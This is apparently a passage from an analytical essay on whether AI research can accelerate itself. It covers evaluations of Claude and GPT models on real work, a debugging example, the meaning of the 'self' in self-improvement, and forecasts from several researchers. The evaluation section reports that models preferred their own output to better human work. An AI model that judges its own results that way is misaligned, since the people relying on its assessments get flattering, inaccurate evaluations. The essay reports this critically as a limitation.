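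Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is fewer than outsiders had tended to assume. This weakens the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs. It doesn't remove the bottleneck on experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

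### Work without a fixed score

Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the answers by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but the two score about the same on the ECI.

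On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may be the most serious fault in a loop where AI judges AI research, because a system that can't recognise the better of two results will discard some improvements and keep some mistakes. Self-training stalls in a similar way when the generation-verification gap closes.

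These tasks come from one organisation, which does analysis and doesn't train models. Even so, the 17-point difference between two models with similar index scores is a reason to be cautious about METR's result, which rests on a similar index. Progress on that index could accelerate without an equal acceleration in research that involves deciding what to try next.

### What the "self" is

None of this evidence concerns a model that rewrites itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as building "the next version of themselves", but that version is a different network. So the "self" that improves is the company's models, staff, computers and data together.

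This larger system does examine itself, in that its engineers and models read logs, run tests, compare versions and look for whatever is slowing the work down. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The diagnosis relied on evidence that any capable engineer could have read. None of Anthropic's or METR's published measurements depends on a model reporting on its own activations.

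The same process would fix the geometry agent's weakness. A test would show that the model misses second configurations, and a person or another copy of the model would add suitable problems to the training data. The next model would then check both arcs of the circle, even though the old one would have learned nothing about itself.

For such a company, there is good evidence for part of premise 6. Better models speed up the work of making better models, so *s* is above 1. The claim that this speedup is enough to make progress accelerate by itself remains unproven, and the one published calibration suggests it was false on average up to mid-2026. METR's later findings make it more plausible.

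The evidence that self-improvement compounds is much weaker for a single agent that edits itself. In *Hyperagents*, the benefit of starting with an already improved meta agent had largely faded after 200 rounds. Evidence from AI companies cannot show that such an agent's improvements compound, because people there choose the problems, judge the results and buy more computers.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without help. His forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if *s* is smaller than *d*. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study about speed gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms)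 would triple its pace by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed largely because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for the parts of AI research where a computer can check the result, which excludes judging whether a research direction is worth a month of experiments.

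Ege Erdil, a researcher who has studied the economics of AI progress, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in the same month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. His forecast therefore covers a wide range, from an intelligence explosion within about two years to full automation after 2040.

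Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expect the pace of change in people and organisations to determine how soon AI affects the world. Their view fits the difference between results on the optimisation task and on Epoch AI's tests. It would be less convincing if models' judgement in open-ended research began to improve as fast as their scores on checkable tasks.
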